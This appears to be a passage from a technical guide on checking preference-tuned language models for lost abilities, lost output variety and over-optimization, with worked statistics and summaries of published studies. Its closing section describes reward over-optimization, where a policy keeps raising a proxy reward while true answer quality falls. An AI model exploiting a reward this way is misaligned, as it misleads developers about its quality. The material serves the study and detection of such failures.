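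Gains and losses balance even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence in each answer. In Llama 2 70B, the gap in probability between the two leading options on MMLU averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore changed wrong answers more often. With one 4-bit method, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

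Suppose a model has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If 5% of the right answers change, it loses 3. If 15% of the wrong ones also change and half of those become correct, it gains 3, and the score stays at 60.

The lost answers can still matter. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips wrote clearly worse answers in a conversation test judged by GPT-4. But every flip in a compressed model is a failure because the model is meant to copy the original, whereas preference tuning is meant to change the model, and a flip from wrong to right is welcome. The number of flips therefore measures how much a tuned model has changed, and any search for damage should focus on the answers that went from right to wrong.

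Flip rates from different papers may not be comparable. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and counted a flip whenever the most likely next token changed. This count includes changes from one good wording to another, and Felicio notes that closeness to the original model is separate from task performance.

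Flips also occur after other kinds of fine-tuning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 13 models before and after training for reasoning. On average, each model went from right to wrong on between 6.1% and 16.0% of test questions. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on competition mathematics despite losing 9.2% of the questions, so it must have gained 23.3%. These models were trained on worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers, so the figures may not apply to preference tuning.

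### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some lost answers were never knowledge. On a four-option question, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and if it guesses again after tuning it will probably be wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of these cases. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ before and after training, they expect chance to produce this share of losses:

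$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

The first factor estimates how many right answers were lucky. If wrong guesses are three times as common as right ones, a model with 20% wrong answers has about 6.7% lucky ones. The second factor is the share of questions that the tuned model gets wrong. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, chance accounts for 6.7% × 0.3, or 2% of the questions, and a raw loss of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper's own version of this example gives about 6%, which does not follow from the formula.)

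Correcting for guessing can change a conclusion. The reasoning model that lost 9.2% of the mathematics questions also lost 12.1% of the questions on GPQA, a hard science test with four options per question. Its accuracy on GPQA rose from 29.8% to 41.9%. The formula predicts chance losses of 13.6%, so guessing could explain the whole loss. Guessing can't explain the loss in competition mathematics in the same way, because those questions aren't multiple choice.

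However, the formula probably corrects too little, because it assumes that a question the model guessed at before tuning is no more likely than any other to go wrong afterwards. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at the other 40, both before and after tuning. It scores about 70 each time, but about 7.5 answers go from right to wrong by chance (40 × ¼ × ¾). The formula predicts only 3, so about 4.5 answers would be counted as forgotten when none had been. A developer can reduce the problem by asking each question several times with the options in a different order, and counting an answer as known only if the model gets it right every time.

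Harmon and colleagues applied the correction to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after various stages of training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved. The study does not isolate the effect of training on preference pairs, but its results suggest that testing mathematics alone could miss losses in other areas.

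### Why "no significant difference" does not show that an ability survived

Suppose a starting model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. The tuned model gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 30 that the starting model missed, so its total falls to 390, a drop of 2 percentage points. The next step is to estimate how large the real change could be.

Both models answered the same questions, so the calculation can use the change on each question instead of treating the two scores as unrelated. With $g$ gained answers, $l$ lost answers and $n$ questions, the change and its standard error are

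$$\hat\Delta = \frac{g - l}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(g + l) - \frac{(g - l)^2}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is 1.67 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, from about −4.8 to +0.8 points. If the developer had wrongly treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the interval would have been wider, from −6.2 to +2.2.

An ordinary significance test checks whether chance alone could easily produce a difference this large if the model's ability had not changed. Here it could (p is about 0.28), so many reports would say there was "no significant difference". But the same data are compatible with a loss of more than 4 points, so the test does not show that the ability was preserved.

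Small tests make this worse. If a model loses 8 answers and gains 3 on a test of 50 questions, its score has dropped by 10 points. The result is still not significant (p = 0.23), and the interval runs from about −21 to +1. A developer could therefore obtain "no significant difference" simply by asking too few questions. (Three logic probes, as in Pollanen's sweep, are far too few.)

An equivalence test assumes that tuning has changed the model's score by too much unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing any results, the developer sets the largest acceptable change. The tuned model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit. In the 500-question example, the model passes with a limit of 5 points and fails with a limit of 3. Failing means that the test can't rule out a loss larger than 3 points, but it doesn't prove that the loss is that large.

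The usual method is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). One test checks that any loss is smaller than the limit, and the other does the same for any gain. Each allows a 5% chance of error, so the confidence interval covers 90%. A developer who worries only about losses can look at just the lower end of the interval.

A drop can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass. Suppose that on a test of 10,000 questions, the tuned model loses 300 correct answers and gains 240. The drop of 0.6 points is significant (p is about 0.01), but the 90% confidence interval runs only from −1.0 to −0.2. The model has almost certainly become slightly worse, but many users would never notice the difference.

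The number of questions needed depends on the share that flip, $f$, and on the limit, $\delta$. If the true change is zero, a test has about an 80% chance of passing when

$$n \approx \frac{8.6\,f}{\delta^2}$$

With 14% of answers flipping, as in the example, this gives about 480 questions for a limit of 5 points, 1,300 for 3 points and 12,000 for 1 point. The limit should depend on the application, since a 5-point loss might be tolerable in trivia questions but not in calculating doses. Passing the test doesn't show which answers changed, so the 40 lost ones are still worth reading.

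### Yuan's test of three abilities

The interval above accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Yuan measured both in the study of company filings described earlier, repeating the tuning with eight random seeds and giving each version 160 questions on each of three tasks.

Yuan set the limit at 5 points, or eight questions, before the main runs. For a task to pass, two intervals had to fall within that limit, one based on differences between the eight runs and the other on differences between questions. The task's score also had to change by no more than 5 points in at least seven of the eight runs.

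| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) | 90% interval from runs | 90% interval from questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Passed |
| Write a structured command for a search tool | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Failed narrowly |
| Choose one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Failed badly |

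The command task shows why both intervals are useful. The runs agreed closely, so more runs would probably have given a similar average on these questions. But the 45 answers lost across the eight runs came from just 17 questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 of the losses. A different set of questions might have included more or fewer like these, which made the second interval wide enough to cross −5. Of the 45 errors, 35 involved the wrong company symbol and only 7 the wrong tool.

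Accuracy on the label task fell in every run, but the final figure ranged from 49% to 77%. A single run could therefore have shown a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

### A collapse that came from the marking

Strict marking almost led Yuan to a false result. Accuracy on the extraction task seemed to collapse partway through training because the model wrote "1" instead of "Item 1". In one run, formatting differences like this accounted for 69 of the 72 apparent errors.

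Yuan noticed the problem in a trial run and settled on the new marking rule before the main study. The order matters because a researcher who loosens the marking after seeing the final scores can make almost any loss disappear. The habit also faded by itself, from 37% of answers across the eight runs at the intermediate checkpoint to 9% at the end.

However, looser marking can hide real faults. If another program expects "Item 1" and stops working when it receives "1", the change matters to that program's users. It makes sense to report one figure for answers with the right content and another for answers in the required form. Before trusting any large drop, a developer should also read a few dozen of the answers that went from right to wrong.

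### What the training measurements said about Yuan's losses

Nearly all of the reward margin in these runs came from rejected answers becoming less likely. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, probably because Yuan had added a likelihood term to the loss. Even with that term, the score on the label task fell by 30 points, so a model can lose other abilities while its reward on preferred answers stays stable.

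The margin also tracked the damage poorly as it developed. Accuracy on the label task had fallen to 58.7% by the time the margin reached about 3, but then recovered slightly to 63.6% while the margin more than doubled.

Two kinds of error lay behind those totals. When accuracy was lowest, 19.6% of answers used labels that did not exist, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". This fell to 10.6% by the end, which accounts for the small recovery in accuracy. The share of answers with a valid but wrong label kept rising, from 14.8% early in training to 25.8%.

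Numerical precision had a larger effect here than in the reinforcement learning example from the section on margins. Yuan trained with the main model's weights stored in 4 bits, then measured the same tuned versions on the original 16-bit weights. The average margin was 7.12 with the 4-bit weights and 2.95 with the 16-bit weights. Pairs about writing style had a wider margin than pairs about choosing the right tool when the weights were 4-bit, but a narrower one when they were 16-bit. All the accuracy figures come from the 4-bit model, so anyone planning to deploy the 16-bit version would need to repeat the tests.

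Yuan suggests that tasks suffered more when their answers looked less like the long prose that most of the preference pairs favored. With only three tasks, this is hard to separate from other explanations, such as how the model had learned each task. Before DPO, Yuan had trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on examples that included search commands and labels but nothing in the format of the extraction task. DPO then changed the same adapter, while the original model's weights stayed fixed. The two abilities that declined, writing search commands and assigning labels, were ones the adapter had been taught. Extraction, which survived, may have depended more on the original model.

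The study has other limits besides its small model and synthetic preferences. The adapter is only 0.034% of the model's weights. The study included no comparison run without the likelihood term. Yuan had already seen results from two of the eight seeds when finalizing the plan, although leaving out those seeds does not change any of the three results.

### Is the ability lost or only suppressed?

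A tuned model may fail a test because it has lost the ability being tested, or because it no longer uses that ability when asked in the usual way. Zheng and colleagues (2025) call the second case "spurious forgetting" and argue that it often explains a fall in performance. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in a model specialized for programming, which might answer a simple question about a US president with code that contained the answer. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem.

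Whether an ability is lost or only suppressed, users who ask in the ordinary way get a worse answer, so both count as damage. The difference matters for repair, because a suppressed ability may need only a new prompt or a little training. A developer can look for a suppressed ability in several ways, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The developer should also try each on the starting model, since the extra help may improve that model too.

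To **change the prompt**, the developer rewords the question, adds a few solved examples and checks the chat template, which is the fixed text and markers that software places around each message. If only certain answers are valid, the software can also prevent the model from writing any others. In Yuan's label task, invalid labels made up 10.6% of the final answers. Even if this restriction had made all of them correct, about 20 of the 30 lost points would have remained.

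Meng and colleagues listed a mismatched chat template as a possible cause of SimPO's losses in mathematics. Their tables allow a partial check, because they tested one published Llama model in two ways. It lost 13 points on GSM8K with five solved examples in the prompt, and 21 points when tested in a different program with no examples. The size of the loss depended on the set-up, but there was a loss in both.

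The developer can also compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed right and wrong answers, as in the earlier checks on probability. For the extraction task, Yuan compared each correct answer with two similar ones that had the wrong section or company. After tuning, the log-probability per token had fallen by 0.10 to 0.23 for the correct answers, depending on the run, and by 0.34 to 0.47 for the wrong ones. The model had become less likely to write any of them, but it favored the correct one more strongly than before. A model that had lost the ability would tend to favor the correct one less strongly.

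Testing for a lost ability requires several answers per question, because a single answer can't distinguish a model that is right 40% of the time from one that is never right. If the tuned model solves a problem in 6 of 16 attempts, the ability has become less reliable but still exists. If it fails all 16, its true success rate on that problem is probably below 17%.

Li and colleagues used a related method, drawing answers from several checkpoints saved during training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each problem in one mathematics competition. When they spread those attempts over eight checkpoints, the model solved at least 19 percentage points more of the problems than when all 64 came from the final checkpoint. Some solutions that had become rare in the final model were evidently more common in earlier checkpoints.

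Extra attempts also make a model more likely to guess the right answer. The same team found that 74.7% of the GPQA questions were answered correctly by at least one of a model's checkpoints, although the final checkpoint scored only 33.8%. But someone guessing at random among four options would get 90% of the questions right at least once in eight tries. Repeated sampling therefore works best on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

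If nothing else brings the ability back, the developer can train a copy of the tuned model on a small number of examples, then test it on different questions. This is quite informative for factual knowledge. For example, if a model can name Lima as the capital of Peru again after training on a hundred questions about European capitals, it probably still had that fact stored, since the training could restore the habit of answering briefly but didn't include the answer. The result is less clear for a skill such as arithmetic, because the model may learn the skill again from the examples. The developer can compare the number of examples used with the number the model originally needed to learn the skill. Recovery after far fewer examples suggests that much of the skill had survived.

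### A loss on long documents and its repair

In 2025, Hugging Face reported that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, did worse on RULER after preference tuning with a variant of DPO. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in very long texts, so ordinary short tests would not have caught the loss. The team traced the decline mainly to an earlier training stage that concentrated on reasoning. The preference data may also have contributed, because its examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens, while the model was supposed to handle 128,000.

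A developer who compared only the first and last versions could easily have blamed preference tuning for the whole loss. Testing the model after every stage avoids this mistake. The test inputs also have to be long enough. Thede and colleagues found long-document abilities largely stable after tuning, but their version of RULER used inputs of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length SmolLM3 was built for.

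The SmolLM3 team repaired the model by merging, which means averaging the weights of several versions. They first merged their preference-tuned checkpoints, then mixed the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long documents, in a 90:10 ratio. This brought the RULER score back to the base model's level.

Merging doesn't always work so well. In CapTrack's experiments on instruction-tuned models, moving the weights back toward the starting model reduced forgetting but also undid some of what the training had achieved. Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably prevent forgetting. A merged model is in effect a new model, so it needs the same ability tests as the model it replaces and a new check that people still prefer its answers.

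## Telling loss of variety from removal of bad answers

Ability tests usually mark one answer at a time, so they can miss mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few near-identical ones. A model that tells every child the same bedtime story could still pass all the tests in the previous section. But variety can also fall because a model has stopped giving wrong answers, which is an improvement, so a developer has to find out which answers disappeared.

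### Why preference tuning narrows the answers

The KL penalty is supposed to keep answers varied, but at the strengths developers usually choose, it does so only weakly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the ideal RLHF or DPO model does when people disagree. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y$ to the only alternative, then

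$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and people prefer the first by 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model gives the first answer 4^10 times as often as the second, or about a million times. Users would almost never see the second answer, even though one person in five preferred it.

Weak preferences can have the same effect when β is smaller. If 52% of people prefer one of two synonyms and β is 0.01, the odds in its favor become about 3,000 to 1. The odds stay unchanged only if people prefer the two equally.

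These are ideal end points, and real runs stop earlier. Some of this sharpening is useful, because people make mistakes when they compare answers. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the human comparisons that Slocum and colleagues used for training, and much of that disagreement may be noise.

Raters' tastes probably narrow the answers further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that raters tend to favor text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose this taste adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to an answer's reward. The ideal model then raises each starting probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and three equally good answers that started at 60%, 30% and 10% end at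 78%, 20% and 2%.

Developers can't easily restore lost variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model tuned with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it often gave the doctor the same name. A temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some with strings that weren't words.

### Measuring variety in 16 answers

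To measure variety, a developer can draw 16 answers from each model to each of several hundred requests, using the same sampling settings for both. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability.

The starting model and the tuned model also have to be tested with the same prompt format. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the chat template alone can reduce the variety of a model's answers. When they gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a plain instruction without the template, the average distance between its completions of the same short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. If a developer tests the starting model without a template and the tuned model with one, some of the apparent loss of variety may come from the template.

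Karouzos and colleagues used several measures of variety, three of which work as follows:

- **Word variety** counts the distinct words and short phrases in the answers, then corrects for length, because longer texts repeat more words.
- **Embedding distance** compares meanings. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It is near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing.
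- **The Vendi score** estimates how many distinct answers there are. The software puts the cosine similarities of all $K$ answers in a table, divides them by $K$ and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if they are completely unrelated. Here is an invented example with four answers to "What should I give a gardener?"

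| | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Buy pruning shears. / Buy a rose bush. / Buy a gardening book. / Buy a rose bush. | Buy pruning shears. / Get them good secateurs. / Hand pruners make ideal presents. / Try quality garden clippers. |
| Distinct words | 8 of 15 | 16 of 16 |
| Embedding distance | 0.83 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 2.8 | 1 |

For simplicity, two answers in this example have a similarity of 1 if they suggest the same gift and 0 if they don't. The starting model's eigenvalues are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, one for each gift. The tuned model never repeats a word but suggests only one gift. Someone who measured only word variety would conclude that tuning had made the model more varied.

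Real similarities usually fall between these extremes. If every pair among 16 answers has a similarity of 0.9, the Vendi score is about 1.8. With four answers and the same similarity, it is about 1.4, so scores are comparable only when the number of answers is the same. The Vendi score is computed from the same similarities as embedding distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

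### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues studied the Olmo 3 family of models to separate this effect from that of preference tuning, since its developers published a copy after each training stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions.

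All the versions come from one pretrained model, but they followed three training paths. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed. The Instruct models answer directly. They started from the Think models' supervised checkpoint, then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources before going through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

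The table shows how much each stage changed average embedding distance, as a percentage of the pretrained model's level.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

After DPO, the Think model had lost two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety, but supervised fine-tuning had caused nearly all of that loss. Each training stage needs its own baseline, as with SmolLM3's decline on long documents. Of the variety that remained when preference tuning began, DPO removed about a tenth in the Think line (4 of 38) and over a third in the Instruct line (23 of 62).

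The small loss in the Think line doesn't show that its preference data were harmless. The model may have had little variety left to lose, since both lines ended at about the same level.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the breadth of the training data affects when a model loses variety, and that two teacher models were too few. This is plausible, but the two lines of models differ in more than their supervised data. The Instruct line started from a model that had already lost variety and regained some of it, and it used different preference pairs. A controlled test would vary only the number of teachers.

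DPO's effect also depended on the task. In the Instruct line, it cut the embedding distance between summaries of the same news article from 0.223 to 0.075, but raised the distance between solutions to school math problems from 0.105 to 0.141. An average over all tasks would hide this difference.

The stories show the same problem with word variety as the gardening example. From the pretrained model to the final Think model, word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6.

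The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers less varied. They made the models skip the reasoning and concluded that variety did not recover. Their table supports this for most tasks but shows an exception for summaries. Without reasoning, the final model's embedding distance on one set of news articles rose from 0.091 to 0.220, while its win rate against reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. The extra variety may therefore have come from worse summaries.

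### DPO and a single template for every article

Preference tuning can itself cause a large loss of variety. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize forum posts. Variety, measured by embedding distance, fell from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.24 when DPO followed.

The figure fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 when the researchers used a larger model's summaries as the preferred answers, both in supervised fine-tuning and in training with DPO or similar methods. About 10% of the tuned models' summaries, including some of articles about food, Greek islands and football, opened with "The article discusses" and went on to report what the author argued or advised. The larger model's summaries did this 10.5% of the time, and the human summaries 0.2%.

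These models also had some of the highest win rates in the study. The judge, another language model, compared each summary only with a human-written one for the same article, so these comparisons could not reveal that a model's summaries all followed one template. A developer can detect this collapse by reading answers to 20 unrelated requests side by side. Comparing 16 answers to the same request isn't enough, because those could vary even if the model used one template for all its requests.

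### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

On six of the Olmo tasks, a program could check whether an answer was correct. Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If the distance falls among all answers but not among the correct ones, the model has mostly lost wrong answers. If both distances fall by the same amount, the correct answers have become more alike.

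The next table applies this to the published figures for the Instruct line. The first two columns of numbers compare the pretrained model with the final one, and the last two cover the DPO stage alone. MATH is a set of competition problems, HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

| Task | All answers, whole of later training | Right answers, whole of later training | All answers, DPO only | Right answers, DPO only |
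|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.094 | −0.061 | +0.036 | +0.039 |
| MATH algebra | −0.089 | −0.062 | −0.061 | −0.043 |
| MATH geometry | −0.097 | −0.058 | −0.083 | −0.058 |
| IFEval | −0.195 | −0.178 | −0.018 | −0.016 |
| HumanEval | −0.318 | −0.032 | −0.017 | −0.014 |
| MBPP | −0.222 | −0.138 | −0.038 | −0.039 |

Over the whole of later training, the answer depends on the task. On HumanEval, the fall among right answers was only a tenth of the total, so most of the lost variety was in wrong programs. On IFEval it was about nine-tenths. On the other four tasks it was between 60% and 70%. (The paper's text says that 38% of the MBPP loss was a real narrowing of right answers, but its table gives about 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The text may have swapped the two shares.)

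The DPO stage looks worse, because wherever it reduced variety, at least 70% of the fall also appeared among the right answers. On the MATH problems, accuracy fell slightly during this stage, so the removal of wrong answers can't explain much of the narrowing. Some of these changes are very small, though, and the figures come from a single DPO run without error bars.

The figure for right answers includes only problems that the model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. The pretrained model solved few HumanEval problems, probably the easy ones, so its figure may be based on different problems from the final model's. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models solved several times, and draw the same number of right answers from each model.

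### The case that lower variety is an improvement

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that the lost variety was mostly worthless. They compared the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on open-ended questions. When the pretrained model's answer contained information missing from the chat model's answer, the pretrained model's answer was usually unhelpful, such as a block of code in reply to an ordinary question. GPT-4 judged both how helpful the answers were and how much their information overlapped.

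They also found that one answer from the chat model could cover views that had taken the pretrained model several answers. On 434 short questions about controversial topics, the pretrained model mostly answered either yes or no. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its answers averaged 412 words instead of 37. Its answers to the same question resembled one another more, but each contained more views.

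This is a good defense for questions that call for an overview, but it doesn't extend to stories, because a single story can't contain the five others the model might have written. The comparison also covers all of the chat model's later training, so it can't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that a model with more good answers can offer more distinct good ones, even if they resemble one another more. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work and 8 of those do different things. A preference-tuned model also writes 32, of which 24 work and 14 of those do different things. The tuned model offers more choice, even though the share of working programs that are distinct has fallen from 80% to 58%.

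They found this pattern in 108 open-ended programming tasks, where they treated two working programs as the same if both produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Preference-tuned models scored higher on variety than supervised ones when broken programs lowered the score, but lower when only working programs counted. The gain came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning. The difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning was not statistically significant in programming, but it was in story writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

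Their measure also somewhat overstates the variety of unreliable models. As defined in the paper, it counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model can raise its variety score by failing some of the time.

The Olmo figures are consistent with both parts of this result. After later training, the models gave many more right answers, and those answers were more alike. A developer should therefore report how many distinct acceptable answers each model gives in 16 attempts and how varied those answers are. If the number rises while the variety falls, a user who wants one good answer is better off, and a user who wants several different ones may be too. If both fall, the model has probably lost something useful.

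### A narrow default or a lost ability to adapt

A model may give every story a happy ending when the request leaves the ending open. If it can still write a good sad ending on request, only its default has narrowed. Losing the ability to write one would be more serious. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested for both changes.

One study used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individual freedom or loyalty to a group. The researchers trained copies of three models toward one side and tested them on new questions. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the models favor the trained side by default. As training continued, the models also became less able to choose the other side when told to. A weaker KL penalty made this loss worse.

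When a model failed to follow the instruction, it chose the trained side whichever side the researchers had requested. The loss appeared later in free-text answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words. A developer should therefore test the form of answer that users will ask for.

Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of two answers matched a given view. When a model failed to adapt on a question, it usually couldn't identify the matching answer either. The researchers then took Llama 3.1 models that supervised fine-tuning had pushed to near zero on both tests, and trained them briefly on identification alone. Both scores rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Such a quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it. But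 the two kinds of question had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format.

The training data were deliberately one-sided, with every preference pointing the same way on a single value. Ordinary preference data mix many topics and opinions, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. A developer can easily repeat the test by asking a question neutrally, then asking for each side in turn, and comparing the tuned model's answers with the starting model's. For creative work, the developer can instead ask for a different tone, setting or ending.

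### Models that vary too much

Comparing a tuned model with its starting model shows how much variety tuning removed, but the starting model may have had too much or too little. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. Their measure, the collision ratio, is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. For a survey question, each chance is found by squaring the share of answers each option received and adding the squares. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three options, two of them agree 38% of the time. If a model's answers split 90%, 5% and 5%, two of them match 81.5% of the time, so the ratio is about 2.1.

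In September 2026, researchers reported results for four small models that had already been instruction-tuned. On surveys of social and political opinion, three of the four were clearly too narrow, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, both Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models were too varied, with typical ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

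If a model starts with a ratio of 0.74, some narrowing would bring it closer to human variety. The study doesn't show that preference tuning does this, because the researchers corrected the models with supervised training on human answers. On the surveys, about 3,000 examples brought all four models within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from that level. One Qwen model started close to it, but its ratio on a US survey rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering.

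A model can have a ratio of 1 and still represent people inaccurately. If it swapped the shares of two options, giving 50% to the one that 20% of people chose and 20% to the one that 50% chose, its ratio would still be 1. A developer who wants a model to reflect a population also has to compare the model's share for each option with the population's.

### When narrowing matters to users

Narrowing does little harm when people want one correct answer. Someone who asks for a date or a unit conversion gains nothing from 16 different replies, and a company that extracts figures from documents wants the same result every time.

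In creative work, however, losing variety does harm that a single user may not notice. A language model acting as judge rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories above the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the final models' stories had become much more alike. This similarity harms people who ask for several ideas and readers who meet the same story from many writers. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar.

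On contested questions, it matters whether the model presents several views or picks one. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, on which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. A balanced answer can mention all four policies, while a model that always recommends only the majority's choice never shows users the other three.

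Repeated sampling is the third case. Developers often have a model try a hard problem many times, then keep an answer that passes a check or the most common answer. Suppose a geometry problem can be solved only with coordinates, the starting model uses coordinates half the time, and 60% of raters prefer a different method. With β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model would use coordinates in about 1.7% of attempts. The chance of it using coordinates at least once in 16 attempts would fall from almost 100% to 24%.

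The Olmo results show a milder version of this. Two models each solved about 49% of the algebra problems in one attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 15 points for the model with more varied right answers and 7 points for the other. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered the share of geometry problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 61.0% to 54.9%, and the share solved in a single attempt from 26.5% to 23.0%. After reinforcement learning, the same line reached 63.3% in 16 attempts and 42.6% in one, so a model with less varied answers can still solve more problems if each attempt is much more likely to succeed.

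## Checking that people really prefer the new answers

A tuned model can keep its abilities and variety without giving answers that people prefer to the original model's. A higher reward is not reliable evidence that the answers improved, because training pushes the model toward anything that raises the reward, including answers the reward model overrates. Past some point, the answers get worse while the reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimization. Detecting it requires a measure of quality that training did not use.

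### A rise followed by a fall

People can't compare answers at hundreds of points in every training run, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

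The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well, with $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second formula is for reinforcement learning. In both formulas, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors start to lower it. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, then falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and to zero at about 55.

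Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops improving the answers.

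Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be applied to another. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

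The gold model is still a model, so it may share errors with the proxies. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers raters choose and the answers that serve them best, so over-optimization against real human data could be worse.

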